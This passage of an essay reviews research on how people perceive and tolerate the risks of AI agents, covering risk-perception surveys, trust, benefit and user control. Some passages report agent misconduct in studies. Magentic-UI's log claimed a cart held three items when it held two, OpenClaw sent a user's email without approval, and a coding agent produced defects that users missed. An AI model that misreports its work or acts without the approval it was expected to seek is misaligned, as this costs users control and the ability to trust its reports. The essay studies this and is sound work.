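That makes it harder to forecast tolerance from the map. The earlier surveys linked dread to a desire for reduced risk and strict rules, but the 2013 survey gives that link little support. A company that knew where its agent stood on both factors could predict fairly well whether people would call it risky, but much less well whether they would find the risk acceptable. The surveys also did not record what people went on to do.

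### A worked example

Fox-Glassman and Weber tried to estimate what each characteristic contributes by itself. They used a regression, a formula that predicts an item's perceived risk from its nine ratings. The formula adds or subtracts a fixed number of points when one rating changes and the other eight stay the same. Four of the nine characteristics had statistically significant effects: voluntariness, newness, control and knowledge among the people exposed.

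A hypothetical hazard could be average in every way except that it is one point more involuntary, one point newer and one point less controllable.

| Change to the hazard | Effect on perceived risk | Predicted perceived risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (average on all nine scales) | | 35.3 |
| One point more involuntary | +10.2 | 45.5 |
| One point newer | +14.4 | 59.9 |
| One point less controllable | −14.7 | 45.2 |

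The result is about the same as the score for surgery. But in the last step of the formula, losing control makes a hazard seem less risky, which contradicts the textbook claim that people fear what they can't control. If losing control had added 14.7 points, the prediction would have been 74.6, almost as high as the score for handguns.

One possible explanation is that people really do associate control with danger, perhaps because skill matters most where a mistake can kill. Fox-Glassman and Weber point out that people knowingly take on several of the risks with the highest scores, such as handguns, smoking, fire fighting and police work. Guns and cigarettes are also fairly controllable by the survey's definition, since a careful person can avoid most of the harm, yet they kill a lot of people. Food coloring is slightly less controllable and hardly worries anyone.

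The other explanation is that the formula can't separate the effects of characteristics that nearly always occur together. To distinguish involuntariness from lack of control, researchers would need plenty of hazards that other people impose but that a careful person can avoid. The survey has almost none. Only nuclear power, pesticides and electric power scored above the midpoint for involuntariness, and none of these scored higher than 4.1 for control. Researchers must therefore estimate ten numbers (one for each characteristic and a starting value) from 30 hazards, with few examples of the combinations that matter. More participants would make each average rating more precise but would not solve this, because there would still be only 30 hazards.

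Newness has the same problem. People exposed to new hazards usually know little about them, and in 2013 the correlation between newness and lack of knowledge was 0.86. The formula adds 14.4 points when a hazard becomes one point newer but subtracts 17.3 when people know one point less about it. If both happen together, as they usually would, the predicted perceived risk falls by 2.9 points. The formula can therefore support the claim that new technologies seem much riskier or the claim that they seem slightly safer, depending on whether knowledge stays fixed.

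Looking at the characteristics one at a time avoids this problem but gives the textbook account even less support. Slovic and colleagues correlated each characteristic with perceived risk across the same 30 hazards, using ratings from 95 lay people:

- Severity: 0.71
- Dread: 0.68
- Catastrophic potential: 0.30
- Controllability: −0.07
- Voluntariness: −0.05
- Familiarity: 0.05

Three of the four characteristics that are supposed to explain public reactions to agents had practically no relationship with perceived risk. They could still matter in combination with other characteristics, and whether a hazard is voluntary might affect how much of it people tolerate without affecting how risky they think it is. But these surveys are not direct evidence that choice, control or newness has a strong effect.

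Slovic and colleagues proposed a better test that uses invented hazards. A researcher could describe eight imaginary computer agents that cover every combination of three features: whether the user or an employer installed it, whether it asks for approval, and whether it has been on sale for ten years or a month. The features would be uncorrelated across the eight descriptions, so the ratings would show the effect of each feature separately. But some combinations may seem unreal, and people would be judging a rather abstract list of features.

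### From deaths to lost files

A more basic limitation of these surveys for studying agents is that they are about death. The severity scale runs up to "certain to be fatal", the catastrophic potential scale is about killing many people at once, and the control scale is about avoiding death or serious injury. Even someone terrified of losing a lifetime of photographs would rate a computer agent at the bottom of several of these scales, as about as dangerous as food coloring.

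Severity had the strongest correlation with perceived risk in the list above, so it would be the worst characteristic to lose. If every agent scores 1 for severity, the rating cannot explain why people fear one agent more than another. The obvious replacement is whether a victim could undo the harm. Catastrophic potential could become the number of people who might lose files, money or privacy on the same day. The wording for voluntariness, knowledge and newness could stay nearly the same, as long as the survey specifies who is exposed. The user and the friend whose messages the agent reads should get separate ratings, because an average would not describe either person accurately.

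The comparison items would also have to change, because all software looks harmless next to handguns and surgery. A better list might include online banking, shared passwords, email attachments and letting a colleague use one's laptop. The same two factors might not appear. Slovic and colleagues left open whether those factors would emerge within a single category, such as different kinds of railroad accident, and computer hazards are a narrow category too.

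The original researchers also chose the characteristics themselves, and people may care about other ones. In one study that asked open questions about industrial hazards, nobody mentioned future generations, although people had seemed concerned about them when answering on a scale. For agents, the scales seem more likely to omit a concern people have than to include one they don't. None of the nine scales covers embarrassment, for instance, which may be much of what people fear from an agent that can send email in their name. Researchers could look for missing characteristics by showing people three things, such as a computer agent, a house cleaner and a robot vacuum, and asking what two of them share that the third lacks. People might answer that the agent and the cleaner can both read private letters, or that the agent and the vacuum both run on software.

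Someone would still have to decide how much each kind of loss counts. For energy technologies, Slovic and colleagues describe an index that weights deaths, illness and public concern separately and adds them up. The ranking of the technologies depended on the weights. Suppose that in every 10,000 tasks, one agent deletes files four times and leaks private data once, while another deletes files once and leaks data four times. If a leak counts the same as a deletion, both agents score 5. If a leak counts five times as much, the first scores 9 and the second scores 21. Technical knowledge can't settle the right weight, which depends on what people value.

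## The view that trust, benefit and worldview matter more

Two people can agree that a computer agent is new, hard to control and able to harm many users at once, and still disagree about whether to install it. One may trust its maker more, need the help more, or worry less in general. Some researchers think such differences matter more than the four characteristics. Part of their case is statistical and concerns how the rating studies handled people who disagreed.

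### What averages hide

In a typical rating study, researchers average everyone's ratings of each hazard before looking for patterns. Sjöberg, a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics, objects in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002) that averaging removes individual differences along with errors, which makes the data look much tidier than people's opinions are. He estimates that hazards' characteristics explain about 20% of the variation in perceived risk when researchers use individual answers, compared with 60% or more with averages. He had already blamed the higher figures on a "statistical illusion" in *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* (1996).

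An invented example shows how this can happen. Four people rate three products from 1 to 7, first for how much they dread each one and then for how risky they think it is.

| Person | Robot vacuum (dread, risk) | Online banking (dread, risk) | Computer agent (dread, risk) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 5, 5 | 6, 6 | 7, 7 |
| Ben | 5, 1 | 6, 2 | 7, 3 |
| Carla | 1, 5 | 2, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Dev | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |
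| Average | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |

The averages match perfectly. But Ben dreads the agent as much as the scale allows and thinks it fairly safe, while Carla dreads it much less and gives it the highest possible risk score. For any one product, knowing how much someone dreads it doesn't help predict how risky they think it is. Across all twelve pairs of answers, the correlation is only 0.14, so dread explains about 2% of the variation in perceived risk.

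Real ratings show a similar drop. Slovic and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between dread and perceived risk when they used averages, but 0.19 when they compared individual people's answers one hazard at a time. *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2005) cites three other teams that found the characteristics explained, on average, 22% to 29% of people's disagreements about how risky a given hazard was.

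### The defenders' reply

Willis and colleagues think the critics stopped averaging and, at the same time, switched from comparing hazards to comparing people. In the invented table, all four people dread the agent more than online banking and also think it riskier. Dread therefore predicts perfectly which product each person will find riskier, but it can't predict that Carla will find the agent riskier than Dev does.

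To separate the two changes, the researchers had 30 people in Pennsylvania rate 34 environmental hazards on 17 characteristics and analyzed the ratings in four ways. The table shows how much of the variation in perceived risk the characteristics explained.

| | Differences between hazards | Differences between people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Averaged ratings | 81% | 66% |
| Individual ratings | 62% | 48% |

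Using individual responses instead of averages reduced explanatory power by 18 or 19 percentage points, and comparing people instead of hazards reduced it by 14 or 15. *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm* (Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2007) examined more conventional hazards in Santiago, Chile, and also found that the two effects were about equally large.

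So Sjöberg is right that averages inflate the results, but averaging accounts for only part of the gap. The 48% is probably too high, because with about 30 answers, a formula with three predictors would explain around 10% of the variation even if people had answered at random. Most of the 17 characteristics concerned damage to wildlife and scenery. They included newness but left out voluntariness, personal control and catastrophic potential, so these results support the method more than they support the four characteristics.

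A company can use averages to predict whether the public will find agents riskier than online banking, but they won't help much in predicting which of its customers will refuse an agent. Acceptability was even harder to predict. In the Pennsylvania data, the characteristics explained only 33% of people's disagreements about whether a given risk was acceptable.

Sjöberg also thinks that dread is probably a result of perceived risk and not its cause. Someone who concludes that an agent will leak their medical records may then start to dread the agent. A correlation between the two can't show which came first, whether or not it uses averages.

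### Benefit, and the feeling behind it

When people rate technologies, they usually see less benefit in the ones they consider riskier. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, cite a 1994 paper by Alhakami and Slovic for this pattern. One might expect the opposite, because people tend to give up dangerous things that do nothing for them and keep risky but useful ones, such as surgery.

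A common explanation is that people consult a general feeling about a technology before they judge it. If they like it, they rate its benefits high and its risks low. Fox-Glassman and Weber note that the idea of experiencing risk as a feeling is so popular that "Risk as feelings" became the title of a widely cited review. If this explanation is right, a user whose agent has just saved them an afternoon of paperwork may think the agent is safer, even though its error rate hasn't changed. But that user has also watched the agent work without an accident, which is some evidence that it is safe. A cleaner test would be to tell people only about a new benefit and check whether they rate the risks lower.

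Brauner and colleagues surveyed 1,100 people from an online panel, matched to the German population on age, gender, education and other characteristics. Each person judged 15 of 71 statements about what AI will do within ten years, such as driving cars by itself or knowing everything about the respondent. They rated how likely each scenario was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the answers to scales from −100 to +100 and averaged them for each scenario.

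Scenarios that scored ten points higher on benefit scored about 7.1 points higher overall when risk stayed the same, while ten more points of risk lowered the overall score by about 5.0 (weights of 0.71 and −0.50 in the researchers' formula). Together, risk and benefit explained 96% of the variation between scenarios.

Two of the scenarios resemble a computer agent:

| Statement about AI in ten years | Risk | Benefit | Overall |
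| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supports me as a helper in my tasks | 2.3 | 29.4 | 17.6 |
| Makes independent decisions that affect our lives | 52.8 | −10.4 | −28.7 |

According to the formula, the difference in benefit should separate the two scenarios' overall scores by about 28 points, and the difference in risk by about 25. Benefit has the larger weight, but risk matters almost as much here because the scenarios differ more in risk. An agent both helps people and makes decisions on its own, and how people see it may depend on which of these its developer emphasizes.

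These are only correlations between averages, so Sjöberg's objection applies. When the researchers averaged each person's answers, benefit still correlated more strongly with overall opinion (0.87) than risk did (about −0.7). But "useful" and "positive" mean nearly the same thing to many people, which could explain much of the difference. A positive opinion is also not the same as tolerance. When people had to choose one priority for governing AI, 45% chose human control and supervision and 13% chose transparency, the next most common answer, which counts against the view that control is secondary.

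How much people need a technology also depends on the alternatives. Sjöberg describes a Swedish railway accident in December 1864, a few weeks after the line from Stockholm to Malmö opened. A freight train hit a passenger train at Sandsjö and killed seven people. The press covered it for months, but people didn't demand an end to the railways. In 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident, Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in which every option involved phasing it out. Sjöberg suggests that the reactions differed because nothing could replace the railways, whereas many people thought electricity could come from other sources. In two later surveys, people's views on whether a technology was replaceable helped to explain their attitudes to it, though less than risk or benefit did.

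People in those surveys saw no clear substitute for information technology. A computer agent is easier to replace, because most users can still fill in forms themselves. A serious accident might therefore turn people against agents more easily than the long history of viruses and fraud turned them against computers.

### Trust, tested on 5G

*Schlussbericht* (Frey, 2021) describes a survey that tested several explanations at once on a new technology, the 5G mobile phone network. Frey, a psychologist at the University of Basel, surveyed 2,919 people in Switzerland in November 2019, after 5G had drawn thousands of protesters. About 65% considered it more risky than not, and 52% would have voted against it. Most expected little benefit for themselves, although 76% expected some for the economy.

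Frey measured dread and unknown risk, along with people's trust in the authorities that regulate 5G, what they knew about 5G, how open they were to progress, and whether they felt physically sensitive to electromagnetic fields. Frey then fitted many formulas with different combinations of these factors and averaged the results, giving more weight to formulas that matched the data better. Averaging made the answer depend less on any one choice of formula.

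In Frey's study of 5G, trust in the regulators was the best predictor of perceived risk, and people who trusted them less thought 5G was riskier. Dread and felt sensitivity were the next best predictors, and Frey does not single out unknown risk as important. This supports the claim that trust matters more than unfamiliarity, but choice and control may still matter, because Frey's measure of dread covered unwanted and uncontrollable exposure.

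Frey also asked whether the risk was acceptable, how people would vote, and whether they wanted more regulation and research. Perceived risk and perceived benefit predicted these attitudes far better than anything else, and perceived risk was an especially strong predictor. So perceived benefit isn't always the better predictor of the two. The German survey asked whether people liked a scenario, while the Swiss one asked what the country should do about a technology, so agents could be popular with users and still face demands for strict rules.

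Trust and perceived risk are correlated, but perceived risk could be what affects trust. People who already fear 5G, for example, may lose trust in the authorities that approved it. To look for a causal effect, Frey ran an experiment when a national expert report on mobile phones and radiation came out. Randomly chosen participants received extracts by mail, and the others received nothing. In January 2020, 839 people answered the questions again. On average, the mailing had not changed how risky they thought 5G was.

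Many people had changed their minds, but in both directions. Changes in perceived risk correlated at 0.19 with changes in dread and −0.12 with changes in trust, so changes in dread explained less than 4% of the variation in how people's views shifted, and changes in trust less than 2%. Trust was a good predictor of who was worried about 5G but a poor predictor of who would become more or less worried over two months. Frey notes in *Risky or not?* (University of Basel, 2021) that the mailing was deliberately subtle and that a campaign could be more pointed. Still, AI companies shouldn't expect a leaflet of accident statistics to change many minds.

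The results on trust are stronger than usual. According to Sjöberg, trust typically explains about 10% of the variation in perceived risk, and some of the higher figures may arise because researchers measure trust and risk with similarly worded statements. It also matters what people are asked to trust. In two Swedish towns that voted against further studies for a nuclear waste site, some residents did not distrust the industry or the experts. Sjöberg suspects they instead doubted whether science had the answers. A user of agents could similarly believe that Anthropic or OpenAI means well but that nobody knows how to stop prompt injection.

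### Who gets the blame

*An integrative framework for mapping the psychological landscape of risk perception* (2024) examines tolerance of ordinary consumer products. In the study, 973 British adults each rated nine products from a list of 54. The ratings could be summarized by three factors: benefits, dread, and how far users are responsible for their own safety. People dreaded older kinds of product more than newer ones, although the usual account of unfamiliarity predicts the opposite.

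The researchers defined risk tolerance as the benefits score minus the dread score. By this measure, people are about equally tolerant of clothes irons and musical greeting cards, although they see irons as both more dangerous and more useful. Benefit raises this measure by definition, so the results can't be evidence that benefit makes people more tolerant.

An experiment with about 3,250 other people is more informative. They imagined buying a product and then learned that it had hurt someone. The researchers randomly varied whether the product had broken safety rules or the user had made a mistake, and whether the victim was a friend or a stranger. Tolerance fell further when the product had broken the rules, and when the victim was a friend. Because these details were randomized, they must have caused the differences, though only in answers about imaginary purchases.

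If agents are similar, losing a folder to a fault in the model should reduce tolerance more than losing it to a careless instruction. Either view can explain that, because a faulty model gives users a reason to distrust its maker and is also a danger they can't avoid by being careful.

### Worldview, or just worry?

In 1982, Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky proposed cultural theory, the idea that people's views about how society should work influence which hazards they fear. If so, people who resent powerful companies would have more reason to take the dangers of agents seriously than people who admire free enterprise. Sjöberg thinks the data give the theory "only the most flimsy support".

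*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) is more favorable to this view. The study used nine questions about AI from a 2024 Pew Research Center survey to sort 5,255 American adults into four groups based on their patterns of answers. The largest group (43%) was mostly "very concerned" about AI's risks, another 29% was mostly "extremely concerned", and 18% was "somewhat concerned". The remaining 11% had mixed views and was the most enthusiastic about AI.

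The two most worried groups also saw speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel as slightly bigger problems where they lived. On a three-point scale where 1 means a major problem, speeding averaged 1.38 in the most worried group and 1.59 in the most enthusiastic one.

Rafe and colleagues take this as evidence for cultural theory, but the evidence is weak. The survey didn't measure worldviews directly, and politics and demographics together were poor predictors of which group people belonged to. The theory also implies that people with different values fear different things, whereas in this survey the same people worried more about everything. Either a general tendency to worry or a habit of choosing the strongest answer would explain that.

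The researchers use trust to explain the one result that departed from the pattern, which was how people compared AI drivers with human ones, but their own figures don't fit that explanation. In the group that rated AI drivers least favorably, 46% distrusted AI with important decisions, compared with 68% and 79% in the two more worried groups, which rated AI drivers more favorably.

Even if it is only a correlation, the link with driving matters for the argument that people who accept driving should accept agents. The people who most need persuading about AI are also somewhat more likely to think driving is dangerous.

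Nationality may matter more than politics. In *Who lets AI take over?*, Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) analyzed answers from 30,994 people in 35 countries about letting AI act as a companion, mental health adviser, teacher or doctor. People were most willing to accept AI as a companion and least willing to accept it as a doctor. Trust in online information was the best predictor of willingness for all four roles. After the researchers adjusted for this trust and other personal factors, willingness still differed between countries by nearly 30 percentage points.

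These are correlations too, so the national differences could come from culture, law or the quality of local doctors. Trusting online information also differs from trusting a company, and none of the four roles gives an AI system access to a person's files. Still, the results suggest that a survey in one country is a poor guide to how people elsewhere will receive agents.

### Where the predictions differ

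The two views make different predictions about what would happen if a company changed one thing about an agent and left the rest alone.

| Change | If the character of the risk matters most | If trust and benefit matter most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent asks for approval before important actions | Tolerance rises a lot | Tolerance rises a little, or falls if the prompts waste time |
| The same agent comes from a company people trust more | Tolerance hardly changes | Tolerance rises a lot |
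| The agent becomes more useful but no safer | Perceived risk stays the same | Perceived risk falls |
| The maker mishandles data in an unrelated product | Tolerance hardly changes | Tolerance falls, even if the agent asks about every action |

If a general tendency to worry matters most, none of these changes would make much difference to the most anxious people.

Researchers could test the first two rows together with Slovic and colleagues' technique of invented hazards, by varying both the approval prompts and the company. The result would depend partly on the size of each change. Replacing a notorious company with a well-loved bank is a bigger change than adding one prompt before the agent sends an email, so trust could appear to matter more simply because the researchers varied it more.

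The two changes also affect each other. Prompts may make a company seem more responsible, and people may assume that a company they trust has given them enough control. So the researchers would have to ask everyone afterwards how much they trusted the company and how much control they thought they had.

They should also ask the same question of people in the position of the friend whose messages the agent reads. An approval prompt gives the user more control but the friend none. If a trusted company's name reassures the friend about as much as it reassures the user, personal control can't be why the name reassures them.

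## Do choice and control make people tolerate an agent?

A user who installs an agent has chosen it and can stop it, while a friend whose messages it reads has neither choice nor control. If the user turns out to be more tolerant, either difference could be the reason. We can't tell which from the hazard surveys, because choice and control nearly always go together in them. With agents they can occur separately, since someone can choose an agent that acts without asking, or have to work with one that asks about everything.

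### One agent, four people

Suppose the same agent, with the same accident record, affects four people. One installed it at home. Another works in an office where the manager has told everyone to use it. A third bought a computer and found the agent already switched on. The fourth is a stranger who sent an email that the agent reads.

| Person | Chose the agent? | Can switch it off? | Benefits from it? |
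| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home user | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Employee | No, short of changing jobs | Perhaps not | Partly, but the employer gains too |
| Owner of the new computer | Not at first | Yes, after finding the setting | Only by using it |
| Stranger | No | No | Hardly at all |

Starr claimed that people accept more risk from voluntary activities, which implies that the home user should be the most tolerant and the stranger the least. The size of the gap is unknown, because reanalysis did not support Starr's factor of 1,000. The later surveys found practically no correlation between voluntariness and perceived risk, so all four people might rate the agent as equally risky and still disagree about whether anyone should be running it.

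Comparing real people in these positions wouldn't show whether choosing an agent makes people more tolerant of it. Most people who install an agent presumably do so because they already think it safe or useful. If they tolerate it better than their colleagues do, their opinion may have led to the choice rather than resulted from it.

An employee who is told to use an agent didn't choose it but may have less to lose. The files belong to the company, which probably keeps copies, and the employee can easily blame the manager who ordered everyone to use the agent. The same person could therefore be more relaxed about an agent at work than at home. That changes if the company holds employees responsible for whatever the agent sends in their names, because they then bear a risk that somebody else chose.

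When a new computer comes with an agent switched on, continued use is weak evidence that the owner tolerates it, since the owner may like the agent or may not have noticed it. Angry posts are also weak evidence of how owners feel, because those who never noticed the agent won't post about it. But an owner who discovers the agent by finding a file it has moved will probably be more hostile than one who was invited to try it.

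Reactance is the urge to resist when somebody takes a choice away. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) cites a 2024 study of it by Adam and colleagues. People felt more satisfied and more in control when they chose to hand over a task themselves, but could react against a system that initiated the handover. This is some evidence that voluntariness matters, but because the people who made the choice also felt more in control, it doesn't show that choice matters by itself.

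The stranger is the hardest to reassure, since no setting on the user's computer gives the stranger a choice. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), people affected by an agent who did not give it the task need notice, a way to contest what happened and an institution accountable for it. Notice would at least let the stranger stop writing to that address. A way to contest what happened might also raise tolerance, but it would not make the exposure voluntary.

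Even the home user has chosen only to have an agent, and not each thing that it does. The rest depends on control.

### Four kinds of control

"The user is in control" can mean at least four things:

- The user can stop the agent. This works only if someone is watching and the harm takes longer than their reaction. It helps against an agent that is slowly filling in the wrong form, but not against one that has just deleted a folder.
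- The user can approve each step. An approval prompt makes the agent wait, so the user needn't be quick. The prompt has to come before the action, though. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes a question that comes after an irreversible action as notification, not control.
- The user can notice an error. Stopping and approving both depend on this, because someone who can't tell a good action from a bad one will approve both.
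- The user can undo the harm. Where this is possible, it requires no watching at all. Baude got the lecture notes back although nobody had stopped the deletion.

On the classic survey scale, respondents rate how far people exposed to a hazard can avoid death or injury through skill or care. For an agent, the closest equivalent is noticing an error and acting in time. A stop button or an approval prompt counts as control on this scale only if a careful person could use it to prevent the harm. The scale barely covers undoing harm, because nobody can undo a death. Respondents could therefore rate an agent as uncontrollable if it never asked for approval but kept a perfect copy of every file, even though its users would rarely lose a file for good. A survey about agents should have four separate questions, on whether users can approve actions beforehand, notice errors in time, stop the agent,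 and undo harm.

Noticing errors is the only one of the four abilities that software makers can't simply provide. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this ability with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that works in a web browser. Its users can edit the plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. Twelve employees of a large technology company tried it on three set tasks, such as adding a pizza to an online order. Excluding attempts that had technical problems or ran out of time, the person and the agent together got 16 of 31 wrong. One participant, who also wanted side dishes, read in the agent's log that the cart held three items and believed it, although the cart held only two.

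The researchers then designed a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another twelve people found errors faster with it, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A sample of twelve is too small for precise estimates, but the result is a reason not to judge a safety display by whether users like it.

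Supervision does help with some problems, such as dark patterns, which are page designs that manipulate people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants were less likely to fall for these designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. But they also paid less attention to the rest of the page. After the agent had picked one product, a participant said, "I did not even see other ones."

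### Feeling in control

People can feel more in control than they are, which psychologists call the illusion of control. Much of the research is about driving. Doğan asked 307 drivers to judge risks twice, once imagining themselves as the driver and once as a passenger. Their answers differed, which Doğan interprets as an illusion of control. Drivers with a stronger illusion tended to have had more accidents.

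A driver has more control than a passenger but can overestimate what that control achieves, since it can't prevent another car from running a red light. *The Optimism Bias and Traffic Accident Risk Perception* reports that drivers were more optimistic about avoiding the kinds of accident they thought they could control, and that optimism increased with driving experience. Perrissol et al. (2011) describe a similar result from a 1993 study by McKenna, in which people were more likely to think they would avoid an accident if they thought the situation depended on their own driving skill.

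If using an agent is like driving, people who approve every step may overestimate how much safer that makes them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the researchers had planted a silent defect, an error that the supplied checks didn't catch. They had warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

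Participants missed 43 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of those cases (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had caught the defect, so confidence was almost useless for judging whether the work was sound. Time spent was a better sign. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it.

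Advanced programmers caught 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, although both had the same power to inspect and change the code. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught a silent defect 12 times out of 24 when it came directly after a task in which the checks had failed, but only once out of 11 when they had done one faultless task in between. These numbers are small and come from a few people, but they fit the way experienced developers behave. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that developers overseeing coding agents treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

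So if tolerance depends on felt control, a company could increase it by adding prompts that prevent hardly any harm.

People can also feel that a technology gives them more control over their lives while they have little control over the technology. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily users of chatbots in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. Many felt that AI had made them more capable, and this often mattered more to them than its errors. One business owner was waiting for a chatbot to finish a presentation for investors when it failed ten hours before the meeting. She wrote the presentation herself but kept using AI. The researchers had recruited only daily users, so the study left out anyone who had given up after such a failure. Still, it suggests that people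 could come to tolerate an agent they can't supervise well if it makes them feel more capable.

### The right to adjust

The best evidence that control changes what people do comes from forecasting experiments. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tried to reduce algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to use an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are.

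In their first experiment, 288 people predicted how real high school students had done on a mathematics test. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy, and they chose between using their own forecasts and a statistical model's. The researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% of people who could not change the model's forecasts chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could completely overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

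The second experiment, with 816 people, tested how much control was necessary. Among people who couldn't change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it. The share was 71% among those who could change them by 10 percentiles, 71% among those who could change them by 5, and 68% among those who could change them by only 2.

Many people seem to value having a say even when it makes little difference to the result. The hope of improving the forecast and earning more is a weak explanation for why people limited to adjustments of 2 percentiles wanted to make them. If all their adjustments had been in the right direction, the average error would have fallen from 17.5 to 15.5 percentiles at best. The bonus changed in steps of 5 percentiles, and both errors fall between 15 and 20, so an average user of the model would have earned nothing extra.

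The effect has held up fairly well. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the experiment with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals, and found a similar increase. Showing some participants graphs of how the model worked had no statistically significant effect on whether they chose it. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in another paper titled *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, only partly reproduced the original findings. In their study, letting people choose the type of algorithm reduced aversion, but letting them choose which facts the model used did not. Combining control over the model with control over its forecasts was no better than either alone.

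Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, used the same test scores but gave 292 people a different choice, between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from another person. The participants knew that both were equally accurate on average. Even when they had to accept the recommendation unchanged, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Being allowed to adjust it raised that share by only 7 percentage points.

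| Experiment | Alternative to the algorithm | Chose the algorithm when they couldn't adjust it | Chose it when they could |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first experiment | Own forecast | 32% | 73–76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, second experiment | Own forecast | 47% | 68–71% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | Own forecast | 51% | 74% |
| Sele and Chugunova | Another person's forecast | 66% | 73% |

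The increase ranges from 7 to 44 percentage points, so the effect of control depends heavily on the alternative people have. When the alternative is their own judgment, people who give up control also give up their own opinion entirely. Most agent users are in a similar position, because they could fill in the form themselves.

In the Swiss experiment, people who could adjust the recommendations were more confident in their predictions (48 on a scale of 100, compared with 41), but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to correct the recommendations with the largest errors. Dietvorst and colleagues, however, had found that the right to adjust improved accuracy, because it persuaded people to use the model when they would otherwise have relied on their own, worse guesses.

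These results are about tolerance in the strict sense, because people had to decide what to use and had money at stake. But a bad forecast could only cost them a bonus, not delete anything or embarrass them. Adjusting a forecast is also more like editing an agent's draft than like stopping the agent halfway through a task or restoring a lost file.

### Wanting control over agents

Two studies from 2026 asked people about agents directly. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz et al., 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life, including travel, personal finance and mental health. Each person judged one randomly chosen task from each area, for 2,601 judgments in total. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

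Respondents chose "the entire amount" 15% of the time and "none" 16% of the time, and most answers fell in between. Refusal was most common in mental health, at 32%, and rare in travel, at 10%. On average, people trusted a team of a human and an AI (3.43 out of 5) about as much as a human worker (3.41). They trusted an AI agent alone less (3.02).

Of the factors the researchers measured, trust in the agent had the strongest association with wanting more automation. Each extra point of trust went with almost half a point more on the five-point automation scale when the other factors were held constant. The amount of collaboration had no detectable association, but the researchers asked how much collaboration the task would need, not how much control the person wanted. People also did not want to hand over less of a task when it affected the well-being of those they cared about, which is discouraging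 for the friend and the stranger, who depend on the user's caution.

In their own words, many people described an agent that does most of the work and leaves important decisions to them. One wanted it to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming". Only 8.8% of the usable answers, however, explicitly included a right to review, approve or overrule. The share who want one is probably higher, because people were asked how the AI should do the task, with no mention of approval. Only people willing to hand over at least part of a task were asked this, and 88% of the whole sample considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI.

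Pochampally and colleagues first asked 64 students at Virginia Tech how they liked to work with automated systems. Only 6% preferred to delegate everything, while 42% were comfortable sharing control and 33% preferred mostly manual control. The researchers then chose 20 of the 64, all computer science undergraduates, and watched them do five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The tasks used invented documents and a test email account.

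The tasks that produced the most different reactions were sending an email to a professor and checking which version of an assignment to submit. The table shows average ratings from 1 to 5.

| | Sending the email | Checking the assignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 3.70 | 4.80 |
| Trust in the agent | 3.10 | 3.80 |
| Wish for the agent to ask first | 4.65 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students objected. One had told it to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a review. The researchers call this "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent acted without permission, even if it did the job well.

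They suggest that students withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to other people, not simply when the stakes are high. But they had classified the assignment task as irreversible too. A more obvious difference is that OpenClaw sent the email itself, but only recommended a file for the assignment and left the student to submit it. If that difference explains the loss of trust, control over the last step is what matters. The students also thought the email task had gone less well, which could explain some of the lost trust. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the effect of the task is hard to separate from the effect of practice.

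Both studies measured how much people wanted control, but neither tested whether having it made them more tolerant. Wheeler and colleagues described hypothetical tasks without varying how much control people would have. In the other study, every student used the same version of OpenClaw, so we don't know whether an approval prompt would have made them more willing to use it. Afterwards, 18 of the 20 students rated OpenClaw as riskier than an ordinary chatbot, but none refused to use it again. Nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks.

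### Separating choice from control

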